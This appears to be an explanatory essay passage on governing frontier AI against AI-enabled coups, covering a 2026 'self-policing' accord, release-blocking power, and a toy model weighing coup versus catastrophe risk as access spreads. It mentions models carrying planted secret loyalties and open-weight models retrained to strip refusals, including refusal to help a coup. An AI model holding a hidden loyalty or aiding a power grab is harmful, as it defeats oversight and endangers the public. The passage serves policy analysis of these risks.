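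The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is the "morally binding" agreement of 29 September 2026 between President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment. While checking them, an auditor could also search for secret loyalties, but the reported promises don't require it, and alignment by itself does not specify whom the AI should obey.

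The White House announced no way to enforce this voluntary accord, though Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". When reporters asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. All three are part of the executive branch, so they are better placed to stop a company leader than a president. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

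OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power an outside body should have over the release of AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed evaluators who could not block a release, while Anthropic wants a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse one. The power to block releases would be more useful against a reckless company, but a president who controlled the regulator could also use it against a company whose models refused to help him. That power would therefore be safer with an agency he could not easily purge.

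### Spreading powerful AI or restricting it

People who want to restrict the most powerful AI point out that a single reckless user may cause a disaster. If a model can break into a well-defended company network for $168, giving it to a million people means trusting all of them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its refusals, including any refusal to help with a coup.

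People who want to spread AI widely reply that somebody always controls a restricted AI, and that person is best placed to take over the state. A terrorist group might kill many people, but it probably couldn't govern a country, and the survivors would still have a government and could try to stop the next attack. If someone succeeded in monopolizing AI, there might be nobody left with the means to resist.

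A simple model with invented numbers shows why the answer may lie in between. Suppose that a group holding a dangerous model alone has a 20 percent chance of using it to take power. If other groups hold it too, a plot works only if every one of them joins in or fails to notice, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of doing so. Each group also has a 1 percent chance of letting the model fall into the hands of somebody who causes a catastrophe. With n groups:

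chance of a coup = 0.2^n

chance of a catastrophe = 1 − 0.99^n

| Groups with access | Coup | Catastrophe | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | practically zero | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Going from one group to three removes most of the danger of a coup and adds little danger of a catastrophe, while going from five to 100 barely reduces the danger of a coup and makes a catastrophe likely. The best number of groups would be higher for an AI that gives good political advice than for one that designs weapons, because terrorists have less use for political advice.

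*AI-enabled coups* reaches a similar conclusion by considering each ability separately. It recommends that companies usually share strategic advice widely. Powerful hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, while others check that they fix the weaknesses they find instead of exploiting them. AI that can do AI research should be available to employees and auditors, so that nobody can use it alone to plant a loyalty. Weapons design should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it.

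The same disagreement comes up over proposals to merge the leading American AI companies into a single national project. A merger could end the race between them and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models. But no other project would then be advanced enough to check the models for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier. The paper advises against a merger unless other dangers make it necessary. In that case, it recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project. Allied oversight has a precedent in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

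Whoever chooses the groups with access could undo much of this. If a president picks all five and each does what he wants, the chance of a coup in the invented example goes back to 20 percent, while the chance of a catastrophe stays at 5 percent. The country would be slightly worse off than if only one group had the model. That is a good reason to guarantee opposition parties and courts access by law, before any president has a motive to refuse them.
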